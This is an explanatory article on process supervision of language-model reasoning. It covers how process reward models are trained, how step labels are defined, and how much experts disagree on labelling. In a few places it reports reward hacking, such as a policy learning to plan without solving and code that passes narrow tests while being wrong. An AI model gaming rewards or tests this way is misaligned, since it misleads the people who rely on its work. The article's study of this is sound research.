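# Process supervision when humans are unsure whether an intermediate step is correct

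## How models are trained on step-by-step feedback

Process supervision trains an AI model by giving it feedback on each intermediate step of its reasoning. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final answer. Both apply mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which work through hard problems by writing out steps before giving an answer. In the early experiments, people called labelers judged the steps, but on a hard problem a labeler may not know whether a step is right. How training should handle this uncertainty is an open problem.

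### One solution, two kinds of feedback

Suppose a model is asked to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 and then give the value of 2x + 1. The correct answer is 23. The model writes four steps and gets the third one wrong.

| Step | What the model writes | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 | correct |
| 2 | x − 6 = 5 | correct |
| 3 | x = 5 − 6 = −1 | incorrect |
| 4 | 2x + 1 = −1 | usually none |

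Under outcome supervision, a program compares −1 with 23 and marks the whole solution wrong. That mark doesn't show that the algebra in the first two steps is sound and the sign error is in the third. Under process supervision, a labeler reads the steps in order, accepts steps 1 and 2, and rejects step 3. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that this extra information matters most on hard problems. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking another attempt wrong gives the model little information unless the feedback also shows where the error is.

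Because outcome supervision checks only the final answer, it also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example about a man who uses six face masks a day. Asked how many he needs for two days, their model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and correctly answered 12.

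### The process reward model

The model being trained to write solutions, called the policy, produces far more of them than people can read. Developers therefore use the human labels to train a second model, the process reward model (PRM), to score new steps.

A PRM is usually a language model with a modified output. It takes in the problem and the solution so far, and at the end of each step it gives a probability that the step is correct. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out how the labels enter. Each label sits at a step boundary, such as a line break, and training ignores the PRM's output everywhere else. For a solution with K labelled steps, the quantity that training drives down is the cross-entropy loss:

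$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - r_i) \,\right]$$

Here y_i is the label of step i (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and r_i is the probability of correctness that the PRM gives to that step. For any step, one of the two terms is zero. Suppose a half-trained PRM gives the first three steps of the example 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. The first two steps are labeled correct, so they add only about 0.02 and 0.05 to the loss. The third is labeled incorrect and adds 2.30, so nearly all the correction applies to it. Once training has lowered its score to 0.10, it adds only 0.11.

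The labels can come from three sources, the original being people. Lightman and colleagues used human labelers to create PRM800K, a public dataset of roughly 800,000 step labels that researchers still use.

Rollout estimates are a cheaper source of step labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model finish each partial solution eight times and counted how many attempts reached the known answer. This count measures how often the model succeeds from a given step, not whether the step is correct.

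The third source of step-by-step feedback is a model acting as a judge. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) placed a plus or minus sign after each step and measured the probability that an existing language model assigned to each sign, using no human labels or answer key. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that writes a verdict on every step, although its training rewards only its verdict on the whole solution.

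### Stopping at the first mistake

Step 4 of the example is hard to label because its arithmetic is right (twice −1 plus 1 is −1), but it builds on a false value of x. A labeler could defend marking it correct or incorrect. Gadetsky and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for labeling each solution with the position of its first error.

In first-error labelling, the labeller marks the earliest wrong step and leaves the later ones unlabelled, so nobody has to judge the steps that follow a mistake. If the first mistake is in step 3, the loss covers only steps 1 to 3. Lightman and colleagues adopted the rule for two other reasons. It keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because both methods then give the same information about a correct solution, and process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake in a wrong one. It also limits the extra labelling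 work, because a person checking a solution without an answer key has to look for its first mistake anyway.

The rule also suits automatic labelling. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error. If no rollout from the middle step reaches the right answer, the error is probably in the first half, so the search continues there. This takes far fewer rollouts than testing every step.

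Some datasets label the steps after a major mistake as incorrect instead of leaving them blank. Uesato and colleagues did this, which was consistent with their labels because each one records whether the steps *so far* are correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the same convention. Anyone comparing two PRMs needs to know which convention each one uses, since a low score on step 4 can mean either that step 4 is wrong or that an earlier step was.

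### From step scores to a reward

A trained PRM gives each step a score, but most uses need a single score for the whole solution. Suppose it scores the four steps of the example solution 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.60, and scores both steps of a correct two-step solution 0.95.

| Way of combining | Wrong solution, four steps | Correct solution, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.95 |
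| Sum | 2.63 | 1.90 |

The product represents the probability that every step is correct. With the minimum, a solution scores only as well as its worst step. Both rank these two solutions correctly, but the sum puts the wrong one first only because it has more steps.

Taking the product of the step scores works about as well as taking the minimum. Lightman and colleagues tried both in their first use of a PRM, best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N solutions to a problem and the PRM is used to select the one with the highest score. With 1,860 solutions per problem, choosing by product gave a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and choosing by minimum gave one on 77.6%. The product slightly penalizes long solutions because each extra factor below 1 lowers it. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions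 each, their PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers alone and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The policy writes solutions, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. When Wang and colleagues gave the reward after every step, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With rewards from an outcome-trained model, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

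The choice between sum and minimum has larger consequences in reinforcement learning. The standard method credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that point on. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that this made training collapse almost from the start. Their PRM gave high scores to opening steps that only planned the work and low scores to incorrect solution steps, so the policy learned to plan without ever solving the problem. They then credited every step up to the lowest-scoring one with that lowest score and gave later steps no credit. With this change, the policy matched the performance of training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. Adding a 10% share of checked answers produced their best model.

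Planning without solving is a case of reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce output that scores well but isn't good. Flaws in the PRM also affect best-of-N selection, but there the policy is fixed, so it cannot learn to exploit them.

### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision on GSM8K. All their policies started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The process-trained policy learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The outcome-trained policy saw only a handful of worked examples, then trained on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. Separately, they trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on final answers and a PRM on human step labels, and used these to choose among 96 sampled solutions.

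They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, which is the share of *correctly answered* problems in which human raters found at least one bad step.

| Policy training | How the solution is chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
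| Outcome | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two approaches nearly tie on final answers. Process training is clearly ahead on reasoning, with an error rate of 11.4% against 19.8% for outcome training, but these figures are less certain than they look. Two raters checked each solution, and the percentages average their verdicts. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the rates fall to 4.8% and 7.9%. If one rater is enough, they rise to 18.0% and 31.7%. Even on grade-school arithmetic, then, the size of the gap depends a good deal on who checks the solutions.

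Surprisingly, although the ORM was trained only on final answers, its step scores agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Recognising a correct step was apparently easier for the model than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because bad steps seldom lead to correct answers in mathematics but may do so in other domains.

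Lightman and colleagues later used harder problems and far more step labels, and found that process supervision also led to clearly better final answers. They attributed the earlier near-tie to scale. In their own data, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision became the better method as the number of labels grew.

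### Step feedback in 2026

Despite that result, checking final answers is now the dominant way to train reasoning where answers can be checked. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), explains that this is mainly because a program can compare answers with a key, or run code against tests, for enormous numbers of solutions without anyone reading them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports on an influential Chinese reasoning model. An early version of the model, rewarded only for correct answers and formatting, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Its developers did not use learned reward models, including PRMs, for reasoning tasks because they were prone to reward hacking at scale and took a lot of resources to keep retraining.

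Step feedback is still used to choose among sampled solutions. Some methods, such as *VeriGate* (2026), add it to answer checking, which is reliable but doesn't show which steps helped. In mathematics, step feedback alone can still outperform answer checking. Gadetsky and colleagues report that training one small model with their PRM, which was built without human labels, led to 4% higher accuracy than training with checked answers, although some reward hacking remained.

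The case for step-by-step feedback is strongest where there is no answer key, or where the final answer alone is not enough to judge the work. Yang and colleagues give the example of proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which a model judges for correctness, completeness and rigour. In medicine, *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step of a model's search for evidence against a rubric, on the grounds that a correct final answer is little indication of whether the model used the evidence faithfully.

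Labelers are also most likely to be stuck in these settings, and the loss above can't represent their uncertainty because each labeled step needs a y_i of 0 or 1. A labeler who has checked a step line by line and a labeler who leans 55 to 45 towards correct both enter a 1, and training pushes the PRM's score towards certainty equally hard in both cases. Uesato and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by dropping labelers who agreed poorly with others, along with problems that labelers had flagged as ambiguous, which removed about 20% of their data. The remaining data fits the loss better, because a label of 0 or 1 assumes that someone knows whether the step is correct.

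## What makes a step correct, and why a labeler may be unsure

A labeler needs a definition of "correct" to judge a step, but researchers haven't agreed on one. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that the best-known papers on process supervision relied on an informal understanding of the term. Different projects have written different rules, so a step that passes in one dataset can fail in another. Some of the apparent disagreement about reasoning therefore comes from different definitions of "correct".

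### Six meanings of "correct"

In the simplest sense, a step is correct if it is true. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues used this standard in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions. They looked for the earliest step that "commits to a false claim" about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning.

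A step is *valid* if it follows from the steps before it. A valid step can still be false if an earlier step is false. For example, "penguins can fly" follows from "all birds can fly" and "penguins are birds." A solution can also state a true result that doesn't follow from its earlier steps, which makes that step invalid.

For a step to be *justified*, the solution must also give the reader enough reason to accept it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to proofs that models wrote for olympiad problems. When a step uses a theorem, the labelers check that the theorem's conditions hold and that the solution applies it properly. They give no credit for saying that X follows from Y unless the solution has justified Y.

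A *useful* step moves the work toward a solution. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) label the actions of agents, which are models that use tools such as search engines. They give their top label, +1, to a step that is factually correct and "clearly advances task completion". Uesato and colleagues also tested for both truth and usefulness, but their test of usefulness was weaker. They told labelers to mark a step as a major mistake if its information was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the solution "without undoing that step".

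A step is *promising* if it makes a correct final answer likely. This is what rollout estimates measure:

$$V_t = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{problem, steps } 1,\ldots,t, \text{ completing model})$$

V_t depends on the quality of the completing model, the one that finishes the solution from step t. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore distinguishes PRMs, which judge the current step, from value models, which predict future success. Gadetsky and colleagues note that some researchers use "PRM" for both.

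*SCAN* (2025) counts a step as correct if at least one rollout from it reaches the right answer. This rule can mislabel a step more often than not. If each rollout succeeds with probability V_t, the chance that the step is labeled correct after n rollouts is 1 − (1 − V_t)ⁿ. Suppose a model recovers from a false step in one attempt out of five. With eight rollouts, the false step is labeled correct 83% of the time. If the problem is hard and the model reaches the right answer from a correct step only once in twenty attempts, that step is labeled incorrect 66% of the time with the same number of rollouts.

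*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* tries to tie the correctness of steps to the final answer with two axioms. The first is that the answer is right if every step is correct, and the second is that the answer is wrong if any step is incorrect. The second axiom often fails. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 24 of the 154 physics solutions with a right answer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians look for the first error in each of 3,400 solutions. On the hardest set of problems, the mathematicians found an error in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer.

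The last meaning matters most where the evidence is incomplete. A step is *appropriate* if it is a reasonable judgement given what was known at the time. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked two physicians to label a model's reasoning about 40 real cases in paediatric urology in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*. In one case, the model noted a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum), a narrowed urethral opening and no obvious signs of an emergency, then leaned towards reassurance and no further imaging. The facts came from the patient's record, but a physician judged the recommendation misdirected and wanted an assessment of the patient's urination and follow-up imaging.

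### Seven hard cases

An ordinary line of algebra is usually correct under all six meanings or under none. The steps below are correct under some meanings but not others. Some of them use the equation from the opening example, 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, whose solution is x = 11.

| Step being judged | True | Valid | Justified | Useful | Promising | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid deduction from a false line: "2x + 1 = −1", after a wrong value of x | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
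| True statement that leads nowhere: "11 is a prime number" | yes | yes | yes | no | no change | yes |
| Lemma that the solution uses but doesn't prove, though it could | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | depends on the reader |
| Error that the model corrects two lines later | no | no | no | no | often | no |
| Hypothesis tried and dropped: "Try x = 10" | no claim made | no claim made | no claim made | a little | no change | yes |
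| Code that always returns 30 for the days in a month, when the tests try only April and June | no | no | no | no | yes, if the tests decide | no |
| Suspected appendicitis, from fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, that proves to be Crohn's disease | no | no | yes, as a suspicion | yes, if it prompts a scan | depends on the next steps | yes |

Published labeling rules treat a step that follows validly from a false one in at least three ways. Pandit and colleagues reject it. If step 1 says that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, they mark both steps wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, distinguishes repeating an error from using it. If a model wrongly reports a dog's bark, a later step that only repeats the claim can pass, but a step that uses it to choose an answer fails. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification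 in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a third category, "accumulation error", for a valid step with a false premise. This approach preserves the most information. Labeling such a step simply "incorrect" can teach a PRM that sound arithmetic is wrong, while labeling it "correct" can reward a policy for building on a mistake.

Projects also differ over which mistake to look for. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their labelers, step 2 of a solution has a body falling from a height of 2R when the height in the problem is R, and step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. Their rule is to mark the first false claim, so the label goes on step 2. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) looked for the earliest "decisive" error in failed runs of coding agents. An error is decisive if replacing that step, and nothing before it, would have made the run succeed.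 They tested 30 of their labels by correcting the step and letting the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. Another step might also have caused the failure, but the test shows that fixing the labeled step changes the outcome, which a judgement of whether the step is true cannot show.

A true but irrelevant step, such as "11 is a prime number", could receive almost any label, depending on the rules. Yeadon and colleagues don't count an irrelevant truth as an error. *PSPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives 0 to a correct step that doesn't help and −1 to an irrelevant one, so even a labeler who knows these rules well could hesitate between the two. *PRMBench* (2025) counts redundancy as an error, although by definition removing a redundant step leaves the solution correct.

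The projects treat the unproved lemma differently because they expect different levels of rigour. It passes under the physics rules, because an omitted derivation is not a false claim. Pandit and colleagues normally require the justification but allow some shortcuts. If the model writes that the second case follows "by a similar argument", the labeler must verify that the argument carries over, which can mean doing the work that the model left out. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it is necessary and affects the solution's validity, which the labeler has to judge.

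Whether a step still counts as an error after it is corrected later depends on what the label is for. It does for Yeadon and colleagues, and also in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), where a model checking the labels must mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it. *InT* (2026), by contrast, describes a method for finding the point at which to redirect a failing solution, so it calls an error "critical" only if the solution never recovers from it.

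A step that corrects an earlier mistake also needs a label, but first-error labelling never provides one because it stops at the mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach, and incorrect if it builds on the mistake. Fan and colleagues similarly give +1 for identifying an error and acting to correct it. Without such labels, a PRM has no direct evidence that going back to fix a mistake is good. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that scoring a solution by its worst step also stops making sense once models can backtrack, because a solution can recover from an error and end up right.

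When a model tries a hypothesis and then drops it, the labeler has to distinguish trying an idea from asserting it. Yeadon and colleagues allow a model to apply conservation of energy, find that it doesn't help and move on, but they count it as an error if the model applies the law wrongly before dropping it. Wang, Xie and Huo are more lenient with coding agents, which often have to test several explanations of a bug. They count a wrong hypothesis as an error only when the agent "has settled on a flawed direction". Fan and colleagues give exploratory actions a 0, so that agents aren't penalised for gathering information they need.

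The code that always returns 30 is the programming version of a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Wang, Xie and Huo define success as passing all the acceptance tests, so this edit would count as a success. Their labelers, who examine only failed runs, would never see it. A labeler who read the code would reject it at once because the function gives the wrong answer for most months.

Whether the diagnostic guess is correct depends on when it was made and how it was worded. If a scan later rules out appendicitis, "the patient has appendicitis" was always false, but "appendicitis is the most likely cause" may have been true before the scan. Kohli and colleagues let their physicians mark a statement as hedged or inconclusive, or as partially true, but count both as untrustworthy in their evaluation. This makes sense for flagging anything a doctor should review, but using the same rule for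 training labels would penalise a model for saying honestly that the evidence was inconclusive.

### Four sources of doubt

A labeler who cannot decide whether one of these steps is correct might give it a probability of 0.5. The reason the labeler is unsure determines what that number means and what would remove the doubt.

*A labeler may be unsure because the instructions don't settle how to label a step.* In one solution from Uesato and colleagues' study, a blank line came just before the final answer. A labeler marked the blank line as the first mistake, while the researchers, looking at the same text, thought the solution was correct. In the physics study, labelers discussing their pilot results disagreed most about how to treat exploration, so the researchers wrote a rule for it. In *CodeTracer* (2026), which covers coding agents, labelers mark any ambiguous step, such as a partly correct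 patch, as incorrect and note the ambiguity.

When a labeler is unsure because the instructions can be read in more than one way, clearer instructions remove the doubt, although a rule that makes everyone agree can still be a bad rule. Adding labelers would only show how many people read the instructions each way, and greater mathematical skill wouldn't help. A label of 0.5 in this case means that the step passes under about half of the reasonable readings of the instructions, not that the reasoning has a 50% chance of containing a mistake.

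*The labeler lacks the skill or the time.* Checking a hard proof is slow even for a specialist. Pandit and colleagues used 52 labelers, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading one solution took them 90 minutes on average, or roughly ten minutes per step, and the longest took up to four hours. Uesato and colleagues used much easier problems, but accepted only 21 of 91 candidate labelers after a test that required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. Zheng and colleagues found that even doctoral-level mathematicians hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves.

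In this situation the step is either correct or incorrect, but the labeler doesn't know which, so 0.5 is an ordinary probability. A more skilled labeler, or the same one with more time, could move it towards 0 or 1. Clearer instructions would help little. Extra labelers help if each is right more often than not and they make different mistakes. For example, three independent labelers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. If all three are guessing, the majority is no better than a guess, and if they share a misconception, their agreement is misleading.

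A reference solution can also help, but only if it is right. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from a well-known public benchmark and found that 16 of the supplied answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

*The problem lacks information.* One of the physics questions, on metal fatigue, required a maximum number of loading cycles but didn't give one. The reference answer assumed 10 million. One million is an equally standard choice, so a model that used it would be marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound. Yeadon and colleagues dropped this question and ten others during labelling because they were ill-posed, too loosely specified or open to more than one defensible answer. Wang, Xie and Huo removed 88 of 500 coding-agent runs because the task description was ambiguous, and another 48 because the tests checked requirements that the description never mentioned.

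More or better labelers cannot supply the missing fact. A project could tell labelers to assume 10 million cycles, but this would change the question. For the fatigue problem, 0.5 would mean that the step is right under one assumption and wrong under the other, and the number would depend only on how much weight the labeler gives each assumption. In diagnosis, 0.5 can have a firmer basis. If half of all patients with the same symptoms and test results have appendicitis, 0.5 is the right answer, and a labeler who gives 0 or 1 is overconfident. Only further evidence, such as a scan, can change that answer. A project can drop an ill-posed physics question, but leaving out every uncertain diagnosis would remove much of what makes medical reasoning difficult.

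*Competent people hold different standards.* Two mathematicians can both know that a lemma is true and see that the solution doesn't prove it, yet disagree about whether the step is acceptable. One may be thinking of a competition, where an incomplete proof loses points, and the other of a conversation between colleagues. Zheng and colleagues allow for such differences by listing four common kinds of error, then encouraging labelers to go beyond the list and use their own expertise.

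Better labelers can't remove this doubt, because nobody has made a mistake. More labelers give a better estimate of how opinion divides, and a value of 0.5 then means that about half of competent judges would accept the step. That value can change for the same step, depending on whom the project recruits. A project can impose one standard through its instructions, as Pandit and colleagues did by choosing competition rules. The votes may then agree, but a PRM trained on them learns only that standard and may mark down a sound but brief argument that many mathematicians would accept.

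## How much experts disagree about steps in mathematics and physics

Two experts who read the same solution usually agree on whether it contains a mistake. They agree much less often on which step the mistake is in, and first-error labelling requires identifying that step. Most of the evidence comes from people who build benchmarks, because they have to settle these disagreements before publishing their labels.

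### The largest measurement

Zheng and colleagues recruited labelers with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics for ProcessBench, their collection of 3,400 solutions. The labelers had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial before starting. Each labeler identified the earliest wrong step in a solution or reported that there was none. The researchers let them consult a reference solution after hearing how hesitant people became without one.

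Three labelers judged each solution at first. If they didn't all give the same result, the researchers added a fourth labeler and then a fifth, stopping as soon as three agreed. They discarded any solution on which no three of the five labelers agreed, for example in a 2–2–1 split. Overall, they discarded about 30% of the solutions. The table gives the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three labelers all agreed.

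| Source of the problems | Level | Solutions with no error | Solutions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH | competition | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Agreement falls in both columns as the problems get harder. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, 26.6% needed all five labelers, meaning two of the five experts disagreed with the published label. The benchmark stores only one step number for these solutions, as it does for the unanimous ones.

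Agreement is 29 to 33 points lower for faulty solutions than for sound ones at every level of difficulty, including grade-school arithmetic. From the easiest problems to the hardest, it falls by 16 points for sound solutions and 19 for faulty ones. Difficulty and having to find a wrong step therefore seem to reduce agreement largely independently.

Part of that drop in agreement comes from the voting format, because labelers who all see a mistake can still vote for different steps, while those who think the solution is sound have only one option, "no error".

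### What the discarded solutions would have shown

These percentages leave out the solutions that the labelers found hardest to agree on. If the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench are 70% of those judged, the labelers judged about 4,860. The first three labelers agreed on roughly 2,240, which is 66% of the benchmark but only about 46% of all the solutions judged. Harder problems usually needed more labelers, so the excluded solutions probably come disproportionately from the olympiad sets.

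The discard rule also treats sound and faulty solutions differently, because labelers who agree that a solution is wrong can still disagree about where the first error is. Suppose two labelers put the first error in step 4, two put it in step 5 and one finds no error. The rule discards the solution, even though four of the five experts agree that it is wrong. Labelers who find no error have no location to disagree about, so three of them are enough to keep a solution in the benchmark as correct, even if the other two choose step 4.

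Removing contested cases from a benchmark can make models look better at finding errors. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find the first false step in physics solutions without seeing the reference answer. On average, the models named the right step in 26.1% of the 107 faulty solutions. The average was 38.2% on the 19 solutions where the human label, a separate model-produced label and the final label all matched. The errors in those 19 solutions were probably clearer, and the labels more reliable, so the difference doesn't show how much of the models' apparent failure came from bad labels.

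Filtering can also inflate the agreement rate. In *AudioProcessBench*, two people checked 200 reasoning traces and agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time, but the researchers had chosen those 200 from traces on which several models already agreed about every step. The result supports the quality of those labels, but it doesn't show how often people agree on an ordinary trace.

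Even a full consensus can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that in under 1% of solutions, the final answer was wrong but the labelers had settled on "no error". Most of these solutions were for olympiad-level problems. The researchers removed them, but could identify them only because the problems had known answers. Proof problems usually have no final answer that could reveal a mistake every labeler missed.

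### Finding an error and finding the step

The physics study measured agreement on whether a solution contained an error separately from agreement on where the error was. Yeadon and colleagues first ran a pilot with nine questions. The lead author labeled the solutions to three of them to serve as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six labelers then independently judged 18 solutions to the other six questions.

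On average, pairs of labelers agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. These figures are rough because they come from only 18 solutions.

The pilot also asked whether the solution was coherent and what type of error occurred, but neither question proved useful and the researchers dropped both. For coherence, 92.2% of the answers were the same, and for error type, two categories took 74.5% of the answers. A high agreement rate can mean that nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly everything, as happened with coherence.

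In the main study, physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models labeled all 237 through a structured debate. One model proposed a label, the second challenged it, and the first gave a final verdict after seeing the second's independent label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the solutions that both labeled. Where both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps chosen at random.

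The 51.4% measures agreement between people and models, not among physicists. The physicists produced 204 labels for 198 solutions, including some that the researchers later excluded, so very few solutions had two human labels to compare. The lead author settled the disagreements without knowing which labels came from people and which came from models.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison between experts, in university mathematics. One expert judged 600 model-written solutions to textbook problems, most of them proofs, and a second expert independently judged 180 of them. The experts had doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications, worked in the relevant subject and could see a reference solution. They agreed on whether to accept a solution 89.4% of the time. When both rejected it, they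 named the same first error in 52.8% of cases. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 43.2% to 62.1%, which is compatible with the physics results.

| Comparison | Is there an error? | Same step | Same or neighbouring step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot: six labelers | 85.9% | 43.4% | 64.3% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, main study: physicists and models | 79.3% | 51.4% | not given |
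| Fang and colleagues: two mathematicians | 89.4% | 52.8% | 76.9% |

These raw percentages make the gap look larger than it is. Two people guessing whether a solution contains an error will often agree by luck, while two people guessing among ten steps seldom will. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

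A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the main physics study, the final labels put an error in 107 of the 237 solutions. Two judges guessing at that rate would agree about 50% of the time, so the 79.3% agreement on whether an error exists corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58. The same correction gives about 0.43 for the 51.4% agreement on location. If the pilot solutions had similar chance rates, the pilot kappas are about 0.72 for existence and 0.33 for location. Labelers still agree less about location after the correction, but the difference is modest in the main study.

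### Why exploratory reasoning causes disputes

Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement in the physics pilot because the wording often doesn't show whether a sentence is a claim or only an attempt.

Suppose a solver makes a false statement in step 3 of a 12-step solution while trying out an idea, drops the idea in step 5, and makes an unrelated mistake in step 9. A labeler who reads step 3 as a claim will mark it as the first error, while one who reads it as part of a trial will mark step 9. They may disagree in this way even if they agree on all the physics. Without the mistake in step 9, they would disagree on whether the solution contained an error at all.

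Yeadon and colleagues describe a solution that contradicts itself but reaches the right answer. The question concerned the rank of a quantum channel, a mathematical description of how a quantum system changes. The model's solution first gave a certain rank as one, then several steps later calculated the same rank as d, the dimension of the system. The first value still counts as an error under the study's rules, but a physicist reading for the final argument could reasonably have passed the solution.

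Such cases are common. In eight of the study's 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the model abandoned the attempt containing the error or later repaired it. Seven more made false side claims that the answer didn't need, and another seven contained a slip in algebra or arithmetic that didn't affect the result. Only two had a serious gap in the main argument. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24, compared with 42 of all 237 solutions. The people and models in the study therefore had the most trouble agreeing on errors that checking final answers can't catch.

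More context can settle some of these disputes. In *ARBOR* (2026), a study of long chains of model reasoning, expert annotators judged places where a model had abandoned a line of thought. In 11 of these cases, about one in eight, they couldn't decide from the text about the abandoned branch. The researchers then showed them the steps that had led to the branch and an automated check of whether it was still viable. The annotators settled nine of the 11 cases, agreeing with the check on seven and disagreeing on two. Some may have deferred to the check, but the two disagreements show that they weren't only copying it.

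### Agreement after discussion

Some projects let labelers see each other's reasons before recording a final result. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions in science and logic, including 392 in physics. The science labelers needed a bachelor's degree in the subject and had to pass a test. They could skip solutions they didn't know enough to judge. Three people looked for the first error in each solution and wrote down what was wrong.

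If the three labelers disagreed, each saw the others' labels and explanations and could accept them or argue against them. In a second round, everyone read the counterarguments and decided whether to change their label. The researchers kept a solution if at least two of the three then agreed. They discarded about 15% of the solutions, including a smaller group in which the final answer was wrong but the labelers had found no error.

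All three labelers agreed on 87.2% of the physics solutions that remained. This isn't comparable with the much lower agreement on olympiad mathematics, because the physics questions came from a broad academic exam set and the figure measures agreement after up to two rounds of argument. It is also unclear how reliable the breakdown by subject is, since the nine subject figures average about 81% but Sun and colleagues report 76.4% overall.

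Discussion can improve the final label, because a labeler who missed a sign error can see it once someone points it out. But a labeler may also give way to a confident colleague, or to the other two. When all three agree after discussion, the final label doesn't show whether the step was obvious to everyone or took two rounds of persuasion. Keeping the original labels as well as the final ones would help with training.

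Hard2Verify relies even more on review. Pandit and colleagues started with a pilot in which they labeled three solutions themselves, went through examples with the labelers and revised the instructions. Every solution then went through one round of labeling and three rounds of review to resolve disagreements. The labelers could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Reviewing a solution took an average of 63 minutes on top of the 90 minutes for grading it, so about two-fifths of the time went into checking other people's verdicts.

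This procedure is well suited to producing a careful answer key for 1,860 steps. It isn't designed to measure disagreement, since each reviewer starts from someone else's verdict and may be less likely to notice a mistake that the first labeler overlooked. The project took more than 500 hours of skilled labour for 200 solutions, even with official solutions for comparison.

### Scoring whole proofs

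Experts also disagree when they grade a complete proof instead of looking for a wrong step. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts then graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme.

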